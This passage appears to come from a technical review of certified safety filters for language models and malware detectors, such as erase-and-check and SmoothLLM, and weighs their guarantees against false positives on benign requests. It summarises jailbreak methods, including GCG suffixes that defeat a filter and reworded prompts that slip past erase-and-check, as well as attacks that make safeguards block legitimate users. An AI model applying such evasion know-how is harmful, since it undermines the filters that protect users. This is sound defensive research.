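That test is the closest in this group to a safety filter, and false positives rose in it even though accuracy hardly changed. With ordinary smoothing, the classifier found 15.0% of the malignant lesions, and 51% of the lesions it flagged were malignant. With cost-sensitive training, it found 41.3%, and 52% of those it flagged were malignant. Together with the accuracies, these figures imply that about 17% of the lesions were malignant and that the false-positive rate rose from about 3% to about 8%. The extra false alarms nearly cancelled out the extra detections in the accuracy figure.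 Even with cost-sensitive training, and with no attack, the classifier missed more than half of the malignant lesions.

### Scores that cannot fall quickly

Cost-sensitive training adapts methods built for both directions. Pfrommer and colleagues design a network whose certificates work in one direction only. Its score g is a convex function, which means that the graph curves upward like a bowl and never dips below any of its tangents. An input is harmful if its score is positive. The slope at an input therefore limits how fast the score can fall as an attacker moves away from it, and the certified radius is

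score ÷ (size of the slope × K),

where K is the most that a fixed preprocessing step can stretch distances.

Suppose a filter scores a single number x as x² − 1 and flags positive scores, so it flags everything above 1 or below −1. At x = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so without preprocessing the certified radius is 8/6, or about 1.33. This is sound, but a third smaller than the true distance to the boundary, which is 2. The tangent can't certify a benign input, because that requires a limit on how fast the score can rise, and a convex function can rise much faster than its tangent.

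The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For small photographs of cats and dogs, this took about 0.002 seconds, compared with nearly 6 seconds for randomized smoothing. The result has no statistical error.

Without preprocessing, a convex classifier that labels two inputs benign must also label every input between them benign. If harmful inputs lie between two groups of benign ones, the filter must either let the harmful ones through or flag one of the groups. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that this restriction matters less as the number of dimensions grows, and they find that some convex classifier could separate all the CIFAR-10 training photographs of cats from those of dogs. Their trained networks were far less accurate. With cats as the certified class and no preprocessing, accuracy was 73.4% on training images and 57.3% on new ones. Because they set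 the threshold to give both classes equal accuracy, about 43% of the new dog images were false positives. With dogs as the certified class, accuracy on new images was 63.9%.

Their main network for this task adds a preprocessing step that raises clean accuracy but generally reduces the certified radii. When they measured attacks by the sum of absolute pixel changes, the network's radii were similar to or larger than those of the other methods they tested. For Euclidean attacks, its radii were generally slightly smaller than those from smoothing.

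Developers can enlarge every harmful input's certified radius by adding a constant to every score, but this also pushes more benign inputs over the threshold. A filter that flags everything would have infinite certified radii, so Pfrommer and colleagues plot certified accuracy against both the radius and the gap in clean accuracy between the two classes.

### Features that an attacker can only add

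Malware detection has used one-sided guarantees for longer, partly because programs have features that are easy to add and hard to remove. An attacker can make a malicious program import a library that it never uses, but removing a library that it needs would break it. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, build a detector around this fact. Their classifier is monotonic: if every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x, then

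f(x) ≤ f(x′),

where 1 means malware and 0 means benign. Adding features can therefore turn a benign verdict into a malware verdict and never the reverse. Microsoft, which describes the method in its own account of malware detection, notes that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to get past such a model.

The guarantee holds for any number of additions, so it has no radius, but it depends on judging each feature correctly. Incer and colleagues went through 13 categories from an earlier detector and kept eight, one only in part. For example, they kept file operations and imported libraries, and dropped internet addresses and the names of the locks that some malware uses to avoid infecting a machine twice, because attackers can change those at will.

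They trained and tested the detector on more than a million programs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 62% of malware, a drop of about 13% from an ordinary classifier that could use every feature. They call this drop the "cost of security". Because they held the false-positive rate fixed, the loss appeared as missed malware. Matching the ordinary classifier's detection rate would require lowering the monotonic classifier's threshold and accepting more than 1% false positives.

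Requiring a classifier to be monotonic is less restrictive than it may sound, because *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one applied to suitably processed features. The loss of accuracy then depends on finding features that are both informative and hard to undo, and the paper proposes learning them together with the classifier. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic* (2018) applied monotonicity to the log of a running program. This lost some accuracy on complete logs, but a malware verdict could never reverse as the log grew, so the detector could act before the program finished.

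A monotonic filter for prompts would produce more false positives. If its features are the words that a prompt contains, and it flags "How can I kill a person?", it must flag every longer text that contains those words, including most crime novels. Erase-and-check is also one-sided, but its guarantee covers only a limited number of added tokens.

Narrowing the threat model helps with malware detection too. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that retraining detectors on attacked files had drastically raised false positives in earlier work. The paper kept false positives low by certifying only against small changes, as measured by a distance designed for the tree structure of a PDF file.

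### Deleting bytes at random

An attacker may also delete or replace parts of a program. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, use a version of randomized smoothing to certify a malware detector against insertions, deletions and replacements. They make many copies of a file, delete each byte of each copy with a fixed probability, run an ordinary detector on what remains of each copy, and take a vote of the results.

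Deletion also protects against insertion, because a copy that happens to lose every inserted byte looks just like a copy of the original. If the deletion rate is 99.5% and the attacker inserts 100 bytes, this happens to 61% of the copies. For any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements, the number of edits covered is

log(1 + ν − μ) ÷ log(deletion rate), rounded down,

where μ is the winning label's share of the vote and ν is the share that it needs. With a nearly unanimous vote and a simple majority rule, that comes to 138 bytes.

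| Dataset | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | none |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

The same 68-byte guarantee lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on one dataset of programs and by 12 points on the other, so the loss on one dataset is a poor guide to the loss on another.

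So far the guarantee has covered both labels equally. To favour malware, Huang and colleagues change the share of votes that each label needs. If 5.4% of the votes are enough for a malware verdict, a benign verdict needs 94.6%. The certificate can then cover up to 582 bytes of edits to a malicious file, but at most 11 bytes to a benign one. Huang and colleagues report a median of up to 582 bytes for malware on Sleipnir2, with the same clean accuracy as before. The detector's votes on most test files were probably so lopsided that the new thresholds changed few verdicts. This would not work for a filter whose benign inputs get mixed votes, because every benign input with more than 5.4% of votes for malware would become a false positive.

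### Provoking false positives on purpose

Pfrommer and colleagues say that a spammer will never try to have a message classified as spam, but *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attackers who make a language model's safeguard flag other people's legitimate requests, to deny those people service. The attacker can insert text into a victim's prompts to trigger the safeguard, or tamper with the safeguard's fine-tuning data. The paper says that users can remove the threat by inspecting their client software and its configuration files, which implies that the attacker first needs a way to alter them.

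A one-sided certificate offers no protection against this sabotage, and a monotonic filter makes it easy. The monotonicity that defeats evasion also guarantees that anyone who can add a flagged sentence to a document can get the whole document flagged.

But a certificate that benign prompts stay benign would often be undesirable. Suppose a filter were certified to classify the question about killing a Python process as benign whatever ten words someone adds. It would then have to pass "How can I kill a Python process? Also, how can I kill a person?" Adding words can make a benign prompt harmful, and the filter should detect that. Certifying benign prompts makes sense only against changes that preserve meaning, such as misspellings or strings of gibberish, and it would give up some of the flexibility gained by certifying only one direction. Neither kind of certificate protects against tampered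 training data, since both assume a fixed classifier. Incer and colleagues explicitly exclude such tampering.

The objection is more serious when someone other than the user supplies part of the input. In a private conversation, the user writes the whole prompt and has nothing to gain from a refusal, so a one-sided proof loses little. An assistant that reads e-mails, web pages and shared files takes in text from strangers, any of whom might want it to stop working. Its operator can screen each source separately, so that one flagged e-mail doesn't block the whole request, and can send flagged requests to a fallback instead of refusing them. The attack also gives operators a reason to measure how small a change makes benign prompts fail, as well as the ordinary false-positive rate. Where sabotage is a real risk, a developer can give errors on benign inputs a small weight instead of zero, as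 Xin and colleagues did with their ratio of ten to one, and accept fewer certificates on harmful inputs.

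## Erase-and-check: the cost of a guarantee on benign prompts

Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check procedure flags a prompt if an ordinary filter flags it or any of its shortened copies. The certificate is one-sided because the proof does not limit how many benign prompts the procedure blocks, so that number has to be measured in experiments.

### Three ways of erasing

The developer chooses d, the largest number of tokens to erase, and a mode that matches where attackers may add text. In suffix mode, the procedure deletes up to d tokens from the end. In insertion mode, which covers one added block anywhere, it deletes each run of up to d consecutive tokens in turn. In infusion mode, which covers scattered tokens, it deletes each possible set of up to d tokens in turn. For a prompt of n tokens, the procedure checks d shortened copies in suffix mode, about n × d in insertion mode, and a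 number that grows roughly as n^d in infusion mode.

Suppose an attacker turns a harmful prompt P into P′ by adding at most d tokens in a way that the mode allows. Then, for any collection of harmful prompts,

average chance that erase-and-check flags P′ ≥ average chance that the filter flags P.

The theorem holds because one of the shortened copies of P′ is P itself. The filter is as likely to flag this copy as it is to flag P without the attack, and the results for the other copies can't cancel the flag. The theorem is stated in terms of probabilities because some filters, including one that Kumar and colleagues built from Llama 2, do not always give the same answer to the same text. The argument extends to attackers who insert k separate blocks, if the procedure checks about (n × d)^k copies.

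A developer can therefore measure the certified detection rate without running any attacks, because it equals the filter's detection rate on unmodified harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues took those prompts from AdvBench, a collection of 520 blunt requests for things like bomb-making guides and help with fraud. The Llama 2 filter detected 92% of them. Their other filter, a small language model called DistilBERT that they fine-tuned for the task, detected all 120 prompts held out for testing. The 92% is an average over 60,000 runs, which removes the randomness in Llama 2's answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. With only 120 test prompts, DistilBERT's perfect score is also compatible with a true rate of about 97%.

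The guarantee is worth having because the DistilBERT filter is vulnerable without it. Kumar and colleagues attacked the filter directly with an adapted version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for strings that get past a model's defences. Twelve added tokens reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero. With erase-and-check around the same filter, the certified detection rate stays at 100% for any attack of up to d tokens.

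The certified rate is also the same in all three modes and for every d. Doubling d therefore covers longer attacks without lowering the certified rate on harmful prompts, and its only drawbacks are more blocked benign prompts and longer running times.

### What the tests on benign prompts found

AdvBench has no benign prompts, so Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 100 "safe and useful" prompts at a time until they had 520. They tested the Llama 2 filter on all of them in suffix mode, and the DistilBERT filter on the 120 they had not used for training. The times are averages per prompt on one graphics processor.

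| Mode and filter | Most tokens erased | Benign prompts passed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, Llama 2 | 0 to 30 | above 97% | up to 20 times DistilBERT's |
| Suffix, DistilBERT | 0 to 30 | above 98% | – |
| Insertion, DistilBERT | 0 | 100% | 0.02 s |
| | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 s |
| | 20 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| Infusion, DistilBERT | 0 | 100% | 0.01 s |
| | 2 | 100% | 0.32 s |
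| | 4 | 100% | 4.59 s |
| | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 s |

In insertion mode, Kumar and colleagues limited the Llama 2 test to 200 prompts and at most 12 erased tokens, because both accuracy and running time worsened significantly beyond that. In infusion mode, they stopped at three tokens and 100 prompts. They also compared one inserted block with two, each up to six tokens long, on 30 benign prompts. Accuracy fell and running time rose much faster with two blocks.

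Benign prompts also take the longest to process. The algorithm, as Kumar and colleagues write it, stops as soon as the filter flags a copy, but it can pass a prompt only after checking every copy. In infusion mode, this becomes impractical as prompts get longer. A 14-token prompt has about 6,500 copies with up to six tokens erased, while a 100-token prompt has about 1.3 billion. At roughly the speed in the table, checking all the copies of the 100-token prompt would take weeks.

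### How errors accumulate

Suppose the filter wrongly flags each copy of a benign prompt with probability e, independently of the others. If there are m checks, including the one on the full prompt, then

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − e)^m.

With e = 0.1%, suffix mode at d = 20 runs 21 checks and has a false-positive rate of 2.1%. Insertion mode at the same d runs 1,811 checks on a 100-token prompt, and its rate is 84%. The next table compares the formula's predictions with the DistilBERT results. The predictions in the third column are for a prompt of about 14 tokens, the average length of the test prompts.

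| Mode, tokens erased | Checks, 14-token prompt | Predicted false positives | Measured false positives | Checks, 100-token prompt | Predicted false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, 20 | 14 | 1.4% | under 2% | 21 | 2.1% |
| Insertion, 20 | 105 | 10% | 1.7% | 1,811 | 84% |
| Infusion, 6 | 6,476 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 1.3 billion | 100% |

The formula fails badly in infusion mode. To match the measured 0.8% with independent errors, the filter would have to be wrong on only one copy in about 770,000. The errors are much more likely to be clustered. Copies of a prompt about Halloween folklore share most of their words, so a filter that passes one will usually pass them all, and if a particular phrase triggers the filter, it will flag most copies that contain that phrase.

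If the checks may not be independent, the false-positive rate can be anywhere between the error rate of the worst single check and the sum of the error rates of all the checks. With e = 0.1% and 21 checks, the range is 0.1% to 2.1%. With 1,811 checks, it is 0.1% to 100%, which is too wide to help a developer, so someone has to measure the rate on prompts like the ones the filter will receive.

Training also lowers the error rate on the shortened copies. Kumar and colleagues added shortened benign prompts, labelled benign, to DistilBERT's training data, with separate versions for each mode. They did not do the same for harmful prompts, because a shortened harmful prompt may be harmless. They credit this training for DistilBERT's better results in insertion and infusion modes. The training data for infusion mode covered deletions of at most three tokens, but the filter still passed 119 of 120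 benign prompts when the procedure deleted up to six.

The Llama 2 filter had no such training, so Kumar and colleagues instructed it to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear, or too short and incomplete. This instruction favours the user when the model is in doubt. However, their program flagged any reply that did not contain words such as "Not harmful", so an unexpected reply counted as a sign of harm.

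Neither approach can remove the false positives that the guarantee requires, which occur when a benign prompt is a harmful one with a few words added. In insertion mode, erase-and-check deletes "not" from "Tell me how not to poison my dog". If the filter correctly flags the shortened prompt, erase-and-check must flag the harmless original too. Training the filter to pass the shortened prompt would let a harmful request through. Suffix mode avoids this mistake because it never deletes a word from the middle, but it must still flag "Tell me how to make a bomb shelter" if the filter flags the same request without its last word.

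### Flagging by majority instead

Requiring more than one flagged copy would reduce the false positives but weaken the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues compared erase-and-check with a version of randomized smoothing, the majority vote over altered copies, that uses the same copies as suffix mode and flags a prompt only if the filter flags most of them. They prove that this version cannot certify a harmful prompt against more than

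the smaller of s − 1 and d/2

added tokens, where s is the number of copies that the filter flags when nobody has tampered with the prompt. If the attacker adds ten tokens, ten of the versions in the vote still contain some of the added text, and in the worst case the filter passes them all. The flagged copies have to outnumber these. With d = 20, the limit is ten tokens even for a harmful prompt that the filter recognises in every shortened form. If the filter recognises only five of the copies, the limit is four. On 50 AdvBench prompts, the best certified detection that the vote could achieve was well below erase-and-check's at all useful attack lengths.

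This comparison covers only harmful prompts. The vote does much better on benign ones, because a benign prompt with one wrongly flagged copy out of 21 passes the vote but fails erase-and-check. A developer could also choose a rule in between, such as flagging a prompt when the filter flags at least two copies. Against an attack of up to d − 1 tokens, this rule would keep the guarantee for any harmful prompt that the filter recognises both in full and without its last token. One wrongly flagged copy would no longer block a benign prompt, but two or more still would. Kumar and colleagues did not test such a rule.

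"Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting" also tests three faster procedures that give up the certificate. RandEC checks a random sample of the copies. With 30% of the copies, it detected more than 90% of the harmful prompts that GCG had attacked with up to 20 tokens, and it can't produce more false positives than the full procedure because it checks only some of the same copies. GreedyEC repeatedly deletes whichever token's removal makes the prompt look most harmful. With nine deletions, it detected more than 94% of the attacked prompts and took at most 0.06 seconds. Its false-positive rate was below 4%, so giving up the guarantee did not clearly reduce false positives in this case, which is unsurprising because GreedyEC searches for the most harmful-looking version of each prompt. GradEC uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to delete, and it detected 76% of the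 attacked prompts.

### How much the benign tests can support

The 98.3% in insertion mode means the procedure wrongly flagged two of the 120 benign prompts. A 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.2% to 5.9%. A rate near the upper end would matter a great deal in real traffic, where harmful prompts are rare. The filter flagged none of the 120 prompts when it checked them whole, so both errors came from checking shortened versions. The single error in infusion mode is compatible with a rate of up to 4.6%.

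The prompts were also short, with at most 33 tokens each, which explains why the insertion results barely change between d = 10 and d = 30. A 14-token prompt contains 95 runs of up to ten consecutive tokens and only ten longer ones, so raising d adds few erased copies to check. For a 100-token prompt, the same change raises the number of copies from 955 to 2,565. The flat figures in the table therefore don't show that raising d has little effect on prompts of ordinary length, such as an e-mail that a user wants rewritten.

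If errors were independent, the two errors, a rate of 1.7% over 105 checks, would imply an error rate of about 0.016% per check, and a 100-token prompt at d = 20 would have a 25% chance of being wrongly flagged. Clustering should make the real figure lower, and so should the larger amount of text left after erasure: the procedure always leaves at least 80 of the 100 tokens in place, while it reduces a 14-token prompt to single words. But a longer prompt also contains more phrases that could look harmful once a few words around them are gone. The data don't show which effect is stronger.

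The subjects of the benign prompts matter as much as their length. Typical prompts asked about the life and contributions of Marie Curie or the differences between Buddhism and Hinduism, and erasing words from these is unlikely to leave anything that sounds dangerous. The training and test prompts also came from the same two sources, so DistilBERT may have learned partly to tell ChatGPT's encyclopaedic questions from AdvBench's commands. If so, both the 98.3% on benign prompts and the 100% on harmful ones would overstate how well the filter would do elsewhere.

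The choice of benign prompts can greatly change a defence's measured refusal rate. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two uncertified defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, on ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming, and both led to refusals of fewer than 1% on average. On XSTest, whose safe prompts use the vocabulary of dangerous ones, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. These figures don't carry over to erase-and-check, because neither defence erases anything, but the benign prompts of Kumar and colleagues resemble the ordinary questions much more than they resemble XSTest.

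### Tests by other researchers

Some filters in use have error rates above the assumed 0.1% per check. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, flagged 33 of 1,805 benign prompts (1.83%) when run once on each. The rate was 1.37% on general instructions and 2.20% on a set designed to provoke over-refusal. If errors occurred independently across checks at the combined rate of 1.83%, erase-and-check in suffix mode with d = 20 would block about 32% of benign prompts.

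*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, provides a rough test of that prediction. Chao and colleagues ran erase-and-check with Llama Guard and an erase length of 20. They wrote 100 benign requests, each on the same topic as a harmful one. For instance, the harmful request for a business model for a fake charity is matched with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Without any defence, the open language model Vicuna refused 9% of the benign requests and Llama 2 refused more than 60%. Chao and colleagues report that none of the defences, with the settings they chose, increased refusals substantially.

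If Llama Guard's errors had been independent, Vicuna's refusals should have risen from 9% to about 38%. They did not, which is good evidence that errors on copies of the same prompt are strongly correlated, although the two tests used different prompts and possibly different versions of the filter. The result is weaker evidence that erase-and-check is harmless to benign users. Llama 2 already refused most of the requests, which hides any that the filter would also have blocked. With only 100 requests, five wrongly blocked ones would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. Chao and colleagues call the exercise a "simple sanity check" meant to catch overly conservative models and defences, and their benchmark marks a new submission as too conservative only if it leads to more than 90% refusals. They also say that some of the benign requests are borderline, so companies might disagree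 about whether a model should answer them.

The same benchmark shows that a certificate's value depends on the quality of its filter. Erase-and-check was the strongest defence in the main comparison, but 17% of the GCG attacks on Vicuna still succeeded, compared with 80% without a defence. An attack combining a hand-written template with an optimised string succeeded 24% of the time, down from 89%. Chao and colleagues had designed these attacks for the undefended model, so attacks aimed at the filter might do better. A more suspicious filter would raise the certified rate, but it would also make more errors on benign text, and checking many copies of each prompt would give those errors more chances to occur.

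Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) are less favourable in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, which proposes a competing method. They name erase-and-check among the methods that reject harmful requests effectively but "tend to erroneously refuse benign ones". Both accounts could be right, because Chao and colleagues check for refusals on one-sentence requests, while Lin, Niu and colleagues judge helpfulness partly by how well models satisfy the specific requirements in 541 instructions. Insertion mode runs more checks on longer prompts, so a procedure that rarely blocks a short question may still block a longer instruction.

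The guarantee covers only attacks that add text to a harmful prompt. If the attacker rewords the request or hides it in a story, no deletion recovers the original and the guarantee doesn't apply. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models. With erase-and-check in place, the attacks had exactly the same success rate however many tokens the procedure erased. Raising d would have added checks on every benign prompt without stopping any more of these attacks.

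## Later certified filters for language models, and what they do to benign requests

Robey and colleagues published SmoothLLM in 2023, the same year as erase-and-check. It also works on altered copies of a prompt. It changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random, sends every copy to the language model, and refuses if most of the replies are refusals. SmoothLLM has no separate filter, so a false positive is a harmless prompt whose altered copies the model mostly refuses. Later authors often use SmoothLLM as a baseline, and much of their work aims to recover the usefulness lost to the random changes.

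### What a vote guarantees

Robey and colleagues' guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Nobody can check this for an attack that they have not seen. Lin and colleagues restate the guarantee in terms of α, the chance that the model refuses a single altered copy. If

α ≥ ½ + √(log(1/ε) ÷ 2N),

then a vote over N copies ends in a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε. With ten copies and ε = 5%, α has to be at least 89%. With 100 copies, 62% is enough.

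This theorem is about voting and has no threat model. The value of α depends on the attack, so the theorem gives no guarantee against an attack until someone has measured α for it. In Lin and colleagues' own tests on the open model Vicuna, their "guaranteed" defence let through 20% of the attacks generated by the automated method PAIR and 38% of those generated by another, AutoDAN-Turbo.

The same inequality also limits how often the vote refuses benign prompts. If the model refuses altered copies of a harmless request at most 11% of the time, a vote over ten copies accepts the request at least 95% of the time. If the model refuses altered copies 60% of the time, the vote refuses the request 83% of the time, counting ties as refusals. Voting therefore reduces false positives only if the random changes seldom make a harmless request look harmful or incomprehensible.

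The table gives the share of responses that met the requirements in Lin and colleagues' 541 test instructions, such as writing a letter entirely in lowercase. Their own method, DR-Smoothing, repairs the altered copies before the model reads them.

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 36.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 19.3% | 17.2% | 34.4% | 47.2% |
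| SmoothLLM | 19.8% | 17.0% | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| DR-Smoothing, random repairs | 30.5% | 28.7% | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| DR-Smoothing, trained choice of repairs | 36.7% | 33.6% | 58.0% | 61.2% |

SmoothLLM lost between 30% and 54% of the satisfactory answers. These measurements come from a competitor, who could easily have chosen poor settings for a rival method. Erase-and-check lost from 25% of the answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 53% with Llama 2. It only passes or blocks a prompt, so each lost answer should be a false positive. These losses are hard to reconcile with Kumar and colleagues' own tests, in which the procedure blocked fewer than 3% of short benign prompts. A single filter screening the same instructions would probably block similar shares for every model, so each model may have served as its own filter.

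Some of the losses from random changes are incorrect responses rather than refusals. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a few words were disrupted in an instruction to write a letter in lowercase, and Vicuna wrote the letter with capitals. A false-positive rate would not count this failure.

### Repairing the altered copies

DR-Smoothing randomly disrupts characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then applies one of seven repairs to the whole copy, such as spell-checking, translation, summary or paraphrase. After the repair, the instruction in the example read "using only lowercase letters", and Vicuna complied. When the vote accepts a prompt, the system answers the original question. On Vicuna, randomly chosen repairs recovered 10.7 of the 18.3 points that SmoothLLM had lost. Lin and colleagues recovered another 6.2 points with a small network that picks the repair, which they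 reward for usefulness on benign prompts as well as for stopping attacks. Using ten copies raises the running time from 0.7 to 7.7 seconds.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt and leave the rest intact and in place, which avoids garbled text. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, never hides the operator's instructions. They also fine-tune the model on prompts with hidden parts so that it learns to infer a request from fragments. When the system keeps 70% of the tokens, they report 94.1% accuracy on benign questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 96.5% for the undefended model and 74.3% for SmoothLLM.

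A second table in the same paper gives an MMLU accuracy of 67.9% for the same setting, which is a more believable score for the model used, Llama 3 8B. The loss at 70% appears small in both tables, but the 26-point difference between them leaves the comparison with SmoothLLM uncertain.

*CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), also hides words but fills the gaps with synonyms from a dictionary, which takes less computation than using a language model. It then groups the copies by meaning and counts only the votes of the largest group, because copies whose meaning has drifted should fall into other groups. It was 91.0% accurate at judging whether a text is positive or negative and 84.3% accurate at sorting news articles. An older method that hides words without filling the gaps reached 84.2% and 82.3%. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for an undefended model, so the accuracy lost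 to certification is unknown.

CluCERT starts by asking a language model to rank the words by importance and dropping the least important ones. This step reduced accuracy by 0.7 points on news articles but not on the positive-or-negative task. It could matter more for a safety filter if it drops the word "not".

### How much the repaired methods still prove

Hiding tokens gives a guarantee because an altered token has no effect on the copies that hide it. But if each copy keeps 70% of the tokens and an attacker changes one token, 70% of the copies contain the change. If the model reacts to that token, all those copies can switch their votes and overturn the majority. A majority vote can rule this out only if each copy keeps fewer than half of the tokens.

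Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report certificates for several changed tokens at 70%. If ρ is the share of copies that hide every changed token, their theorem requires the winning label's lead in the vote to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof printed below it gives 2(1 − ρ). For one changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the lead must exceed 0.4 under the theorem and 1.4 under the proof. The proof's condition can't be met, because a lead can't exceed 1. The last column of the next table applies the condition from the proof, for a long prompt and a unanimous vote.

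| Tokens kept | Exam accuracy | Certified changes reported (median) | Most changes the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 40% | 62.4% | 18 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |

The setting with the good result on benign requests therefore has no valid certificate, and the settings that have one score 6 to 34 points lower in exam accuracy than keeping 90% of the tokens. The proof also compares prompts position by position, so it covers replaced tokens but not inserted or deleted ones, although the attacker Cheng and colleagues describe can insert and delete tokens too.

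CluCERT's certificates cover an average of 1.58 replaced words on the positive-or-negative task and 3.51 on news articles, but they apply to changes in the shortened text. An attacker edits the full text, and one edit may change which words the language model keeps. The grouping step raises a similar problem. The bound on how far an attacker can shift the vote applies to all the copies, but the system counts only those in the largest group, and a changed word could alter which group is largest.

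Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, give a bound that needs no assumption about the attack or the model. They treat the worst possible detector as a packing problem. Each altered copy has a certain probability of arising from the original prompt and another of arising from the attacked one, and the worst detector flags the copies that are most typical of the original and least typical of the attacked prompt. If each token has a probability β of being hidden and the attacker changes d tokens, the result is

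share flagged after the attack ≥ share flagged before − (1 − β^d).

With β = 10% and two changed tokens, only 1% of the copies hide both changes. If the detector flags 99.9% of the copies of a harmful prompt, the bound guarantees that it still flags at least 0.9% after the attack. That is too few to certify a majority rule, but enough to certify a filter that flags a prompt when 0.5% of its copies look harmful.

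By hiding tokens, Chen and colleagues certify an average of 2.00 changed tokens on AdvBench's harmful requests, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the detector. Certifying two changed tokens at their setting of β = 10% requires a threshold no higher than 1%. Replacing tokens at random instead gives an average of 2.02. They put the ceiling at 2.12, because changing a word or two can turn a request about a bomb into one about a cake. They report that the certificates fall further short of the ceiling on longer requests. For SmoothLLM's random character changes, the same method certifies an average of 3.84 changed characters, without Robey and colleagues' assumption.

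To keep false positives down, Chen and colleagues worded the detector's instructions so that it flagged none of the normal requests in several datasets. But with such a low threshold, requests that resemble harmful ones can still be flagged. The question "Tell me how not to poison my dog" has eight words. If we treat words as tokens, copies that hide only "not" make up 4.8% of all copies. If the detector flags those copies, the filter flags the question, even if the detector passes all the others.

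For attacks that only append text, Chen and colleagues hide or replace tokens in the added part. At β = 25%, they certify about 6.4 appended tokens on average, while the attacks in their tests append 20. Raising β extends the guarantee, but at 100% the procedure ignores everything after the opening part of the prompt. They consider this setting undesirable because a few added words can change what a request means.

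### Verifying only the last step

Kezins and colleagues leave the attacker's edits out of the problem. The filters they study turn a text into a list of numbers. A final step then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Verifying this step alone is easy. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each filter, drew a box around the resulting points and calculated the lowest score anywhere in the box. Each number contributes to the sum separately, so the lowest sum is at a corner:

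lowest sum = b + sum over i of the smaller of wᵢ × lᵢ and wᵢ × uᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of the i-th number, lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the box in that direction, and b is a constant. If the score at this corner is above the threshold, the filter flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact, and it first rotates the box to fit the data more closely, which does not affect the scores.

The certificate covers any text whose numbers fall inside the box. It doesn't show that a reworded harmful text stays inside, because that depends on the rest of the network, which nobody verified.

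Every box contained points that the filter would pass, for all three filters and at both thresholds. A single box had to contain such points, because each filter scores some of the toxic texts inside the box below both thresholds. Drawing several smaller boxes around clusters of points did not help. To flag every point in BERT's box, an operator would have to set the threshold below 0.070, but the filter already flags most benign texts at 0.13.

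Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same points, and calculated the share of the fitted distribution that lies above the threshold, which they call the coverage. The table gives the coverage at each filter's best-balanced threshold and at its "pessimistic" threshold, where the filter catches all 100 harmful test texts. The table's counts of benign texts follow from the reported accuracy and precision.

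| Filter | Threshold | Coverage | Harmful texts caught, of 100 | Benign texts flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 0.48 | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT, pessimistic | 0.13 | 100% | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2, balanced | 0.37 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2, pessimistic | 0.15 | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 0.80 | 80% | 100 | 3 |

BERT's rise in coverage from 55% to 100% comes with nearly ten times as many false positives. For GPT-2, eight more points of coverage come with 58 more false positives among the 100 benign texts. With so few benign texts, the false positive rates are quite uncertain. A count of 59 false positives is compatible with a true rate between 49% and 69%, and Llama's 3 with a rate between 0.6% and 8.5%. Kezins and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same 200 texts they used to measure the errors, so results on new texts would probably be somewhat worse.

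Coverage is a poor guide to how much harmful text a filter catches. The Llama filter caught every harmful text in the test with 80% coverage, and the BERT filter caught 86% with 55% coverage. The probabilities describe the fitted curve, which may not match the real texts well. BERT's 100% is a rounded figure for the curve, since one of the known toxic texts scored 0.070, below even the pessimistic threshold.

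### Guarantees on average risk

A guarantee can also apply to a whole stream of requests. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) runs a language model on calibration prompts, scores the risk of each answer with a guard model, and derives an upper limit on the average risk of future answers. If the average score on 500 calibration prompts is 5%, the limit is about 7.5% with 95% confidence. The theorem is worded as if the limit held for each answer, but the proof bounds the average.

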